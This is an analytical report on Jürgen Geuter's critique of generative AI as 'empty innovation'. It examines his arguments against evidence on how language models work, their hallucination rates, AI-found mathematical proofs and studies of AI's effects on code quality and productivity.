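# Jürgen Geuter's critique of generative AI

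## Who Geuter is and what he means by "empty innovation"

Jürgen Geuter is a German computer scientist, writer and speaker who lives in Berlin and publishes under the name tante. He became known for criticising blockchain and metaverse projects and has since turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training data. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text one piece at a time. Geuter mainly criticises what he calls "empty innovation", in which organisations adopt such systems because they count as innovative, while the problems they were supposed to solve remain.

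Geuter holds a diploma in computer science with a minor in philosophy and no longer has ties to academia, according to *Jürgen Geuter / tante* (2024), his speaker biography for the Austrian festival Elevate. He writes the blog Smashing Frames and has written for ZEIT Online, Spiegel Online and Golem, among others. He also advises political parties and the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, according to the introduction to *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* (2026), his interview with the magazine Surplus. He calls himself a Luddite, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

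### From blockchain to AI

Geuter made a version of this argument before he applied it to AI. On 14 December 2022 he appeared before the Bundestag's digital committee as an expert on the metaverse, a shared virtual world on which Facebook had bet its future, and Web3, a plan to rebuild the internet on blockchains so that people could trade everything on it as digital tokens. According to the verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 24. Sitzung* (2022), he reminded members that he had also sat there in 2018, when blockchains were going to revolutionise supply chains and handle people's identities. He said none of it had happened and called the whole business "innovation theatre".

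OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before that hearing. Geuter's written answers, *Fragenkatalog Öffentliche Anhörung „Web 3.0 und Metaverse“* (2022), mention neither ChatGPT nor image generators, and this report does not document his reactions to either during 2022 and 2023. On 1 March 2024 he spoke on a festival panel about AI and democracy. On 27 May 2024 he introduced his new term in a talk at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society where people took a very sober view of the AI hype, according to heise online's *re:publica 2024* (2024). The talk's announcement, tante's *Empty Innovation* (2024), lists blockchain and NFTs, the metaverse and the earlier wave of "Uber but for X" start-ups, but not generative AI. The next morning he appeared with the technology critic Paris Marx in a live podcast, tante and Marx's *"Tech won't save us" live* (2024). AI became his main example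 only in an essay of December 2024.

Geuter first developed the concept to describe technologies that hardly anyone used, then applied it to generative AI, which is widely used.

### What the term means

Geuter's essay (2024, in *KI*), published in the German social science journal PROKLA, starts from a dictionary of economics, which describes innovations as the novelties that accompany technical, social and economic change. In this usage, an innovation is the wider change that a new thing, the invention, brings about. Geuter's example is the assembly line, a technical and organisational invention. The innovation was the radical change in how people organised and did their work, and in who held which kind of power over it.

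Geuter distinguishes empty innovation from innovation theatre, in which companies hold hackathons and design-thinking workshops that produce no measurable improvement and may not be meant to. He finds innovation theatre fairly harmless, since at worst some employees lose an afternoon. In empty innovation, many organisations actually adopt the same hyped invention at about the same time, see no measurable improvement, and defend the adoption on the grounds that it is innovative. His earlier examples are blockchains for running an organisation's internal processes, and public authorities that suddenly wanted Scrum, a method by which software teams manage themselves. He writes that AI is today in many places the same sort of thing.

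The argument has four premises:

1. An innovation is a structural change, and a new device alone does not amount to one.
2. Many AI projects bring no measurable change in the problem their sponsors name.
3. The sponsors justify them as innovative anyway.
4. The projects take money and attention away from solutions that people already know.

Geuter concludes from these that empty innovation does more harm than an ordinary failed project, because it blocks things that would have worked.

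### The uses he accepts

Geuter says that not all AI is empty innovation. He counts machine translation as a real innovation. It improved sharply with the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017, and browsers now translate foreign websites on the spot. He adds that professional translators may feel less enriched by it. His other examples are object recognition, which lets people search their own pictures, and support for certain steps in medical diagnosis.

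The transformer also underlies the language models he attacks, so the underlying technology cannot be what makes a project empty. His good examples all have a definite task and something to compare the result with. New translation software, for instance, can be tested against the software it replaces. His 2022 answers to the Bundestag follow the same pattern. Geuter dismissed the metaverse but described virtual-reality headsets as standard equipment in architecture and design, where people use them to look at a building before construction starts. He was less positive about headsets for medical and maintenance training, where usable prototypes existed but often could not show a complex procedure in enough detail for trainees to learn it from them alone.

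### The care-sector example

Geuter's fullest example outside climate policy is care for the old and the sick. Germany has too few care workers, and some people propose AI as the way to keep the system running and affordable. Geuter argues that the shortage comes mainly from bad working conditions and that neither chatbots nor robots with AI can feed or wash care home residents, so AI does not address the shortage. He says ministries and care providers nevertheless put large sums into AI experiments, partly to be innovative and partly because they see no alternative, even though the care system is short of money and the experiments will bring in hardly any.

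This is a good argument against a bad proposal, but it has gaps. Geuter cites no specific project, budget or trial result from the care sector, so his claim that nothing measurable has changed rests on reasoning about what chatbots can do. That reasoning covers only part of the job, since care workers also write records, plan rotas and hand over to the next shift. Software can't wash patients, but by cutting paperwork it might give a nurse another half hour to do so, and paperwork is plausibly one of the bad working conditions Geuter has in mind. The employer could let the nurse keep that time, which would improve the job, or use the saving to cut a post, which would leave the shortage of care unchanged. Finding out which happens would require evidence from care workplaces.

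Geuter is still right that sponsors who say a language model will ease a staff shortage should explain how, and that calling it innovative doesn't explain this.

### Do the premises hold?

Geuter concedes that there is no agreed definition of innovation. This is harmless, but his use of two different standards is a problem. He counts the assembly line as an innovation because it changed work and power, whether or not workers were better off, but calls an AI project empty because it fails to *improve* anything. Generative AI could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Geuter himself thinks it tends to worsen working conditions and shifts public debate, which are both structural changes. The same problem applies to the "Uber but for X" start-ups, which he lists as empty while complaining in the same sentence about machines that make labour rights disappear.

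Reading the definition narrowly, as the essay's wording allows, avoids this problem. Geuter asks whether the *promised* structural effects on the *stated* problem have arrived. On that reading, an empty innovation can have many consequences, but not the promised ones. "Empty" can then describe a project and its sales pitch, but not AI as a whole.

The clearest evidence that sponsors push such projects for the sake of novelty comes from blockchain. At the 2022 hearing, the software developer Lilith Wittmann told the committee that a search of the federal funding database turned up more than 65 million euros for projects with "blockchain" in them. She described ID-Wallet, an app for digital identity cards and driving licences that the government launched in September 2021 and withdrew after three days because of security problems. She said the education ministry and the federal printing works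 then used the same concept for digital school certificates, against the advice of the federal IT security office. She spoke of innovation for innovation's sake, according to the Bundestag transcript.

The essay offers less evidence of this kind for AI, and its care example even counts against Geuter's claim. A ministry that thinks AI is the only way to keep the care system going is arguing that AI solves a problem. The argument may be poor, but it doesn't appeal to novelty, so Geuter overstates when he writes that adopters *always* justify empty innovations by innovation itself.

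The premise about lost money is the weakest as it stands. Money spent on AI trials harms nurses only if it could otherwise have gone to them, and a research ministry usually cannot pay wages out of its innovation fund. In 2022, Geuter made a more modest complaint about German funding for virtual reality. He said the programmes tried to subsidise science fiction into existence and neglected the question of which technology helps whom, and where. Spending the same research money better would answer that complaint without raising any care worker's pay.

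In the 2026 interview, Geuter says that people know what could be done about the climate crisis, the welfare system and health care, but that many of them simply dislike the answers. If dislike is the obstacle, the budget for chatbots is irrelevant, and the real harm is that AI gives politicians a respectable reason to wait. Geuter says roughly this about climate policy in the PROKLA essay, where he presents AI as the future innovation that permits people not to act today. This seems plausible but is hard to prove, because nobody knows whether a government without AI as an excuse would have raised care workers' pay.

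### How long to wait

Geuter doesn't say how much time must pass before an innovation counts as empty. He hardly needed to for blockchain, because its defenders were still asking for time in 2022, when the technology was 14 years old, only a little younger than the iPhone. He could also check in 2022 whether promises from 2018 had been kept. The PROKLA essay, by contrast, appeared two years after ChatGPT.

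Others at the hearing wanted more patience. The marketing professor Philipp Rauschnabel said that people tend to meet new technologies with scepticism and often underestimate their uses. According to the Bundestag transcript, Ronja Kemmer, a Christian Democrat, cited AI as a precedent, saying that the debate had been full of references to "Terminator" five years earlier and that AI was now part of everyday life. The argument has some merit, but it can be made for any new technology, however much time has passed, and it would have applied equally to ID-Wallet.

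The Semantic Web, which Geuter discusses in his written answers, doesn't fit neatly on either side. Presented in 1999, it was a plan to make websites readable for software. Its formats were complicated and, according to Geuter, hardly caught on outside universities. Yet some of its realistic ideas went into HTML5, the current standard for web pages, and are now ordinary technology. A critic who had called the programme empty after five years would have been right about it as a whole but wrong about the ideas that went into HTML5.

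Much of the case against the metaverse was that few people used it. Geuter mentions a virtual party that the EU put on for about 400,000 euros and that drew five to ten guests at its peak. He wrote that Facebook and Twitter had succeeded because they offered a service that struck a nerve, and that Web3 had nothing of the sort. ChatGPT clearly did offer such a service. It had gained 100 million users by February 2023, according to a figure cited in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of chatbot hype by Bareis (2026). Geuter therefore can't use low demand as evidence against generative AI. He has to show that the problem remains even though many people use it, which requires studies of productivity and quality.

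The sensible rule would be to hold sponsors to their own deadlines. Before the purchase, they would state the problem, how they will measure it, and the date by which it should have shrunk. Blockchain failed a similar test on supply chains. The essay gives no checkable, dated promise for AI in care homes.

### The "Everything Machine"

Such promises are scarce partly because of how companies sell AI. In 2025 Geuter wrote on his blog that it is marketed like an "Everything Machine". Jim Nielsen's August 2025 note *Friction and not being touched* quotes the passage, which says that vendors present AI as a solution in itself rather than as specific tools that solve specific problems in specific ways. A translation program can fail at translation, but no single failure counts against a product that is for everything, and the buyer can always find another use for it next quarter.

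Geuter ties this to friction, the small resistances that technology companies like to remove. He says they mostly want to smooth the path of the customer's money, and compares this to casinos keeping clocks and daylight away from gamblers. He also argues that someone with a machine for everything never has to acknowledge another person again and is left, in the words Nielsen quotes, with a frictionless relationship with themselves. This is a prediction, and the quoted passage gives no evidence for it. Generality is also not a flaw in itself, since firms were able to find out whether personal computers, which have no single purpose either, helped with payroll.

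Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg, has since studied how the marketing worked by coding the metaphors and recurring motifs in six chatbots' websites, public statements by prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He finds four building blocks in the hype: companies presented language models as if they held knowledge, users and journalists panicked over the chatbots' uncanny behaviour, the press portrayed technology giants as locked in battle, and well-known figures spoke of apocalypse or salvation. ChatGPT's early landing page presented it as an Everything Machine by inviting users to "Ask me anything", and Meta's chatbot used nearly the same line.

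The study does not fully support Geuter, however. In a footnote, Bareis notes that three of the six chatbot pages, those for Le Chat, WatsonX and Gemini, were more sober and avoided exaggerated promises. Some vendors were therefore not selling an everything machine, at least on their front pages. He also finds that the battle metaphor came more from the newspaper than from the chief executives. The press articles all come from one newspaper, and the study includes no investment figures. It describes how people talked about chatbots, but it cannot settle whether they exaggerated, because Bareis's definition of hype already includes exaggeration and implausibility.

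Geuter and Bareis also disagree about what a critic should do. *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* (tante, 2025), a talk given in Vienna in January 2025, asks whether the "open" and decentralised technology favoured by Geuter's own side really carries the values its supporters want. One slide reads "means are not ends". *Looking At What Is* (Geuter, 2025), a talk announcement from June, promises a method for judging technologies by their actual properties and effects. Bareis doubts that this sort of criticism works against hype, because he thinks any engagement, even criticism on grounds of plausibility, draws more attention to it. He would rather ignore the people who spread the hype or challenge their standing to speak. That may be sound advice for a newspaper, but a care home considering a vendor's offer still has to find out what the software does.

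## Whether language models reason or only produce likely text

In his PROKLA essay, Geuter writes that a language model works like the keyboard on a smartphone. It takes the prompt and computes the likeliest next word, then repeats this until it has produced a text. He says that the text isn't based on coherent thought, and that the system has no view of the real world or of logical connections. The result is invented facts, which he calls "bullshit", a term he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He adds that AI systems can reproduce and apply the data of the past, and asks how anyone is supposed to find new solutions there.

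Geuter's essay treats three separate inferences as one. He argues that language models don't reason because they predict the next word, that their output is bullshit because they are indifferent to truth, and that they offer no new solutions because they are trained on past data. Any one of these inferences could fail even if the other two hold.

### How a model picks the next word

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it stretches of existing text, and the formula assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the system runs the formula on the prompt, picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the formula again on the longer text. (The units are often fragments of words, called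 tokens.)

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". With invented numbers, the formula might give the probabilities in the second column:

| Next word | Probability from the model | At temperature 0.5 | If the system always takes the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 80% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Sydney | 15% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Perth | 1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

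Geuter's description matches the last column. Chatbots usually draw the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so with the figures in the second column, 15 users in 100 would read that the capital is Sydney. Operators can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature. The system raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities, which makes Canberra even more likely.

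The random draw helps explain why the same question can get a right answer at one time and a wrong one at another. A model with a 99% chance of answering correctly has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a hundred attempts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Always choosing the most likely word would remove the variation, but it would not help where that word is wrong.

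### Does word-by-word output rule out reasoning?

Geuter is right that language models produce text one word after another, but so does a person dictating a letter, whether or not they have thought about it. "Computes the likeliest next word" describes a result without specifying how the model computes it.

When a reliable text gives two eight-digit numbers with a multiplication sign between them and an equals sign after them, the most likely continuation is the correct product. There are about eight quadrillion such pairs, far more than any training text could list, so a system that predicted the product well for new pairs would have to do something equivalent to multiplying. The example doesn't prove that any given model does this. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) recalls writing in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at such multiplication.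 At the time he dreamed of a system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. He admits he had not imagined that within five years AI would find the proofs themselves.

The keyboard comparison also leaves out a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training raises the probability of the words in the attempts that passed. If two of 16 attempts at an equation succeed by a method that people seldom write down, the training makes that method more likely, whereas imitating text would favour the common method. The model still assigns a probability to each possible next word, but those probabilities now depend less on what is common on the internet and more on what tends to lead to a correct answer. This training has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, according to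 an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Someone may reserve the word "reasoning" for beings that understand what they say, and a correct answer from a model does not refute them. By that definition, the model doesn't reason because it lacks understanding, not because it produces text word by word. The definition also doesn't help predict which problems the model will get wrong.

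### Bullshit and hallucination

Geuter thinks language models produce what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without regard for whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying because a liar needs an opinion about what is true in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care and may say something true by accident. Geuter rejects "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false output, because it makes the machine sound human.

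The objection is fair, because "hallucination" suggests a mind that normally perceives the world and is temporarily failing to, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. But Geuter breaks his own rule a few paragraphs later, when he asks whose problem is solved by a machine that sometimes lies without anyone knowing when. On Frankfurt's account, a machine with no concern for truth cannot lie.

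The larger difficulty is that a system can be indifferent to truth and still be reliable. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but people trust it because it is built so that its reading changes with the temperature. A language model learns to imitate what people have written, which is only loosely connected to the facts. Training on checked answers strengthens that connection, but only where answers can be checked.

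Figures for 2026 show how much the connection varies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it produced a false answer instead of admitting ignorance. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed these rates:

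| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 94% |

A rate of 86% means that a model answers falsely on 86% of the questions it does not get right, not that 86% of all its answers are false. If a model with that rate got 60 of 100 questions right, it would answer about 34 of the remaining 40 falsely and decline the other six.

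*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the benchmark in November, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Without the 45% condition, a model could reach zero by declining every question. If the new version counts the same way as the old one, Gemini 4 Carbon would give at most two or three false answers per hundred questions.

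All these models produce text one piece at a time, but they differ enormously in how often they confidently state something false. Next-word prediction therefore cannot by itself explain a model's rate of such errors. Differences in training, which companies can change, are the likelier reason.

Geuter's complaint still has plenty of practical support. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions. The tally isn't an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, and some of the rise probably comes from wider use. But an invented citation looks exactly like a real one, and people whose job includes checking citations have filed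 them. "Bullshit" describes this danger well because the text reads fluently and gives the reader no warning.

### Can past data yield new solutions?

When Geuter asks about the data of the past, he assumes that old material can yield only old solutions. Human researchers also learn from existing work. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of theorems use known mathematics. In May 2026 he suggested that an AI result from that year might remain a rare event, partly because it relied on known mathematics. By September he had conceded that this view "did not age well".

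A system that works with a proof checker also gets information that was never in its training data, because the checker can determine whether each step follows in an argument nobody has written before.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than nine in ten. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it solved 63% of the 372 fully and special cases of another 27%. For 42% there was a complete certificate from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs, which are harder to attribute to luck.

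Later that month AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The science journalist 许 (2026) explains the puzzle with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches allow about a thousand settings, and each additional switch doubles the number. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be put in this form.

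In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can escape this kind of growth. Their hypothesis states that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of switches. A clever method might make $c$ small, but never zero. Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

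$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. For any choice of $c$, the exponent therefore eventually falls below $cn$, so the constant in the hypothesis doesn't exist. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.75 for $2^{64}$ (about 18 quintillion) switches and 0.5 for $2^{256}$.

Anthropic's model reached the same conclusion independently. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than determining whether one exists. Both companies had their results checked in Lean. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended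 result, for a slightly weaker bound that is still enough.

This is hard to reconcile with Geuter's third inference. The data of the past contained 27 years of research that assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. A system that merely continued this literature would have kept assuming it. The word "bullshit" also fits the proof poorly, because bullshit reads well whether or not it is true, while this proof was correct but very hard to read. 许 reports that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable" and that his team prepared a clearer one before publication. The checker also tested whether the proof was valid, even if the model did not.

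The result has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store such an input. Computational Complexity notes that the result also brings nothing new for finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, knew of no direct practical implications of the earlier October results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in those papers would find practical uses for some of them. In Geuter's terms, these are inventions, and nobody yet knows which of them will become innovations.

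Fortnow defends a more modest form of Geuter's doubt. He believes that the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Later in November, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved a simpler variant, VP versus VNP, which many experts saw as a necessary first step, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. P versus NP remains open, but it is a very hard test, and a system can fail it and still find plenty that is new.

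### Tasks with and without a checker

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a program can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they ran their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

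This supports Geuter better than the comparison to a phone keyboard does. The problems he cares about, such as how to keep care workers in their jobs or how to cut emissions, are much harder to score than the translations he accepts. Nobody can test 16 care policies overnight and train a model on the two that worked.

But the gap has a different cause from the one he gives. If producing text word by word ruled out reasoning, it would rule it out in mathematics too. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is hard to define, which would account for the pattern. The gap could therefore narrow if researchers found good ways to score open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence limits what a buyer should expect from current systems on open-ended work, but it does not support the idea that the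 technology is only a better keyboard.

### Intelligence and usefulness

Geuter's technical argument confuses whether a language model is intelligent with whether it can do a given task. A pocket calculator, for example, gets sums right without thinking.

Some of his conclusions depend on whether these systems are intelligent. He objects when journalists and scientists describe statistical systems as increasingly autonomous machines with almost human mental powers, and he dislikes the term "hallucination" for the same reason. The proofs of October 2026 show that a system can produce a new and correct argument, but people can still disagree about whether anything in the system understood it. The proofs also make "pattern recognition" a poor guide to what the system can achieve.

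Geuter's main charge, empty innovation, doesn't depend on whether language models are intelligent, so he could drop the comparison with the phone keyboard and keep the charge.

Geuter also claims that the quality of AI-written text and code is uncertain. This claim is closer to the technical argument, because he derives it from how models generate text. The derivation is weak, since the same mechanism produces both checked proofs and invented court cases. A buyer needs to know the error rate for the task and how much time people spend finding the errors. Geuter cites some figures of this kind for program code and summaries.

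## Productivity, quality and slop

Companies sell language models to offices and programming teams mainly to save time. In his PROKLA essay, Geuter answers that people save time but lose certainty about quality, because nobody knows which parts of the output are wrong. He grants that this may matter little for the emails of management consultants. But somebody has to check text or code that does matter, and he fears that employees will get less time for tasks that take as long as before.

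### What checking costs

Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to read a long submission and summarise it. With a chatbot, the clerk has a draft after 10 minutes, which saves 50. Comparing the draft with the submission takes 30 minutes, and repairing a faulty draft takes another 40. If $p$ is the share of drafts that turn out to be faulty, the average summary takes

$$10 + 30 + 40p$$

minutes. This reaches 60 when $p$ is 50%, so the chatbot saves time as long as fewer than half of its drafts are faulty. The limit depends heavily on how long the check takes:

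| Minutes spent checking each draft | Share of faulty drafts at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 45 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 0% |

In the last row, the clerk gains nothing even if every draft is perfect, because good drafts look the same as bad ones and have to be checked too. If one of ten drafts is faulty and each takes 30 minutes to check, the clerk spends 440 minutes on them, compared with 600 by hand. If the software reliably marked the faulty draft, the job would take 140 minutes. Not knowing where the error is therefore adds 300 minutes, far more than the 40 needed to repair it. Geuter is right to emphasize this problem.

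This calculation assumes that the clerk catches every error. If one faulty draft in ten slips through and takes ten hours to fix later, each faulty draft adds an average of 96 minutes of work, and the gain disappears when about 21% of drafts are faulty, instead of 50%. People make mistakes too, though, and an office where a second person already reads every summary doesn't need to add the full 30 minutes.

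Some work is much quicker to check than to do. Programmers can run code and see whether it passes their tests, although tests miss some errors. In a comment on *AI For The Skeptics*, an April 2026 article on the hardware hobbyist website Hackaday, a software engineer said he reviews every line an AI produces and still saves time, because he reads code faster than he writes it. Someone who has to read a 60-page submission to check a one-page summary has no such advantage. Geuter's argument therefore holds for some tasks and fails for others, and only measurements can show which.

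### The studies he cited in 2024

Geuter cites three studies on code and summaries. They tested systems that are now several generations old, so their results are evidence about generative AI at the time he wrote.

Geuter reports that developers with AI support have up to 41% more errors in their code. The number comes from Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?*, which compared 351 developers who had access to GitHub's coding assistant Copilot with 434 who did not. Uplevel sells software that measures the work of engineering teams, and its data science arm did the study on the company's own customers, according to its press release (Lang, 2024). The study compared the first months of 2023, before the one group got Copilot, with the same months of 2024. The bug rate of the developers with Copilot was 41% higher. They did not finish more work, and the time they took for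 each set of changes fell by 1.7 minutes, which Uplevel calls inconsequential.

A rise of 41% would mean, for example, that 14 in 100 sets of changes contained a bug instead of 10. The figure is the measured difference between groups, so Geuter's "up to" is misplaced. Uplevel knew who had access to Copilot but not who used it. Access was not assigned at random, and firms may have given it first to teams with newer and more fault-prone projects. Uplevel describes the results as "not causal" in its report, and on the web page Geuter links to, it says only that Copilot "may negatively impact code quality". Geuter could have used the study to make a stronger point. He describes a trade-off between productivity and quality, but Uplevel found lower quality with no gain in productivity.

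His second source on code is *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), a study by GitClear, another company that sells analyses of programmers' work. It covers 153 million lines of code that programmers changed between 2020 and 2023. "Churn", the share of lines reverted or substantially revised within two weeks, rose from 3.6% in 2021 to 5.5% in 2023. Copied and pasted lines rose from 8.4% to 10.5% of changes. Moved lines, a sign that programmers are tidying up old code for reuse, fell from 24.8% to 16.9%.

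Churn is a fair measure of repair work, so this study is relevant to Geuter's argument. But Harding and Kloster did not know which lines an AI had written. They assumed that Copilot's share of use was zero in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and found that churn rose with it, with a correlation of 0.98. A correlation that high means little with so few yearly figures, since anything else that grew over those years would also correlate with churn. Their much-repeated statement that churn would double by 2024 was a projection, made by having an OpenAI model fit a curve to the earlier years. A follow-up, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), extended the data to 211 million lines and reported that copied lines outnumbered moved ones for the first time.

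Geuter concludes from such studies that code quality is falling and that security holes and critical errors are increasing. GitClear's figures support the claim about code quality, though the reservation about causes still applies. Harding and Kloster measured churn and copying but did not count security holes.

### The Australian summaries

The third study is closest to the clerk's problem. Geuter writes that the Australian financial regulator tested AI summaries and found them so bad that checking and reworking them took longer than writing them from scratch.

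The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), hired Amazon Web Services to run the trial in January and February 2024. Amazon chose Meta's Llama2-70B model and had it summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Ten ASIC employees got the same task, according to the news article that Geuter cites (much of it reproduced in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*). Five assessors then scored both sets without knowing that a machine had written some of them. Information Age (2024) reported that the human summaries got 61 of 75 points and the machine's got 35.

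That result is a clear defeat on quality, but it doesn't measure time. The report gives only the assessors' opinion on extra work. In a passage quoted by the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, they generally agreed that the outputs "could potentially create more work" in their current state, because of the fact-checking or because the original was clearer. The site's article kept the hedge, with a headline saying that the technology "might" make more work. Geuter turned this into a finding that checking took longer than writing, which the trial does not support.

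The stronger reason for caution about the bad result is that the testers spent only one week improving the model and its instructions. ASIC itself expected later models to do better. The sponsor's interests don't explain the result. Amazon had a competing model, but it also sells AI services and was unlikely to want to put a customer off them.

Two details from the episode support Geuter more than his own summary does. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the AI's work "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", according to Information Age, but according to Amazon's draft report, some summaries did contain misleading information. When the journalist at interest.co.nz later asked a newer Llama model to summarise the article about the trial, it got most things right but attributed Meta's model to Amazon. The journalist thought a reader without technical knowledge might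 miss the error. A single wrong detail in a good summary is harder to find than a bad summary, so better models do not necessarily reduce the time needed for checking.

### Does AI mean more work in the end?

In September 2026 the magazine Surplus published an interview with Geuter under the headline "AI means more work in the end". The introduction attributes a narrower claim to him, that it is an economic misunderstanding to think introducing AI always makes a company more productive and efficient. This claim is easy to defend, because a few failed projects are enough to refute "always". The headline needs much more evidence because it is about AI's net effect on work.

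The best support for it comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers still believed it had made them faster, as *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* recounts. The trial avoids the main weakness of the Uplevel study, since the same people worked with and without AI and did not choose which tasks allowed it.

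METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first one. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning participants | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
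| Second trial, new participants | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI could have made no difference. METR thinks these estimates of the speedup are too low. Many programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lost the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup but thinks programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

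The 19% figure applied to experienced people working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't support a general claim about AI.

Users report much larger gains when asked directly, but there is good reason to distrust their estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. March 2025 falls within the period of the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and concerned value instead of time. But METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated.

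Faster programming doesn't guarantee that a company gets working software sooner. *93% of Developers* reports that DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, has linked AI adoption to both more deliveries and greater instability. Geuter described this trade-off in 2024, but he doubted there was any benefit.

### How close a finished draft comes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can do its employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). People graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

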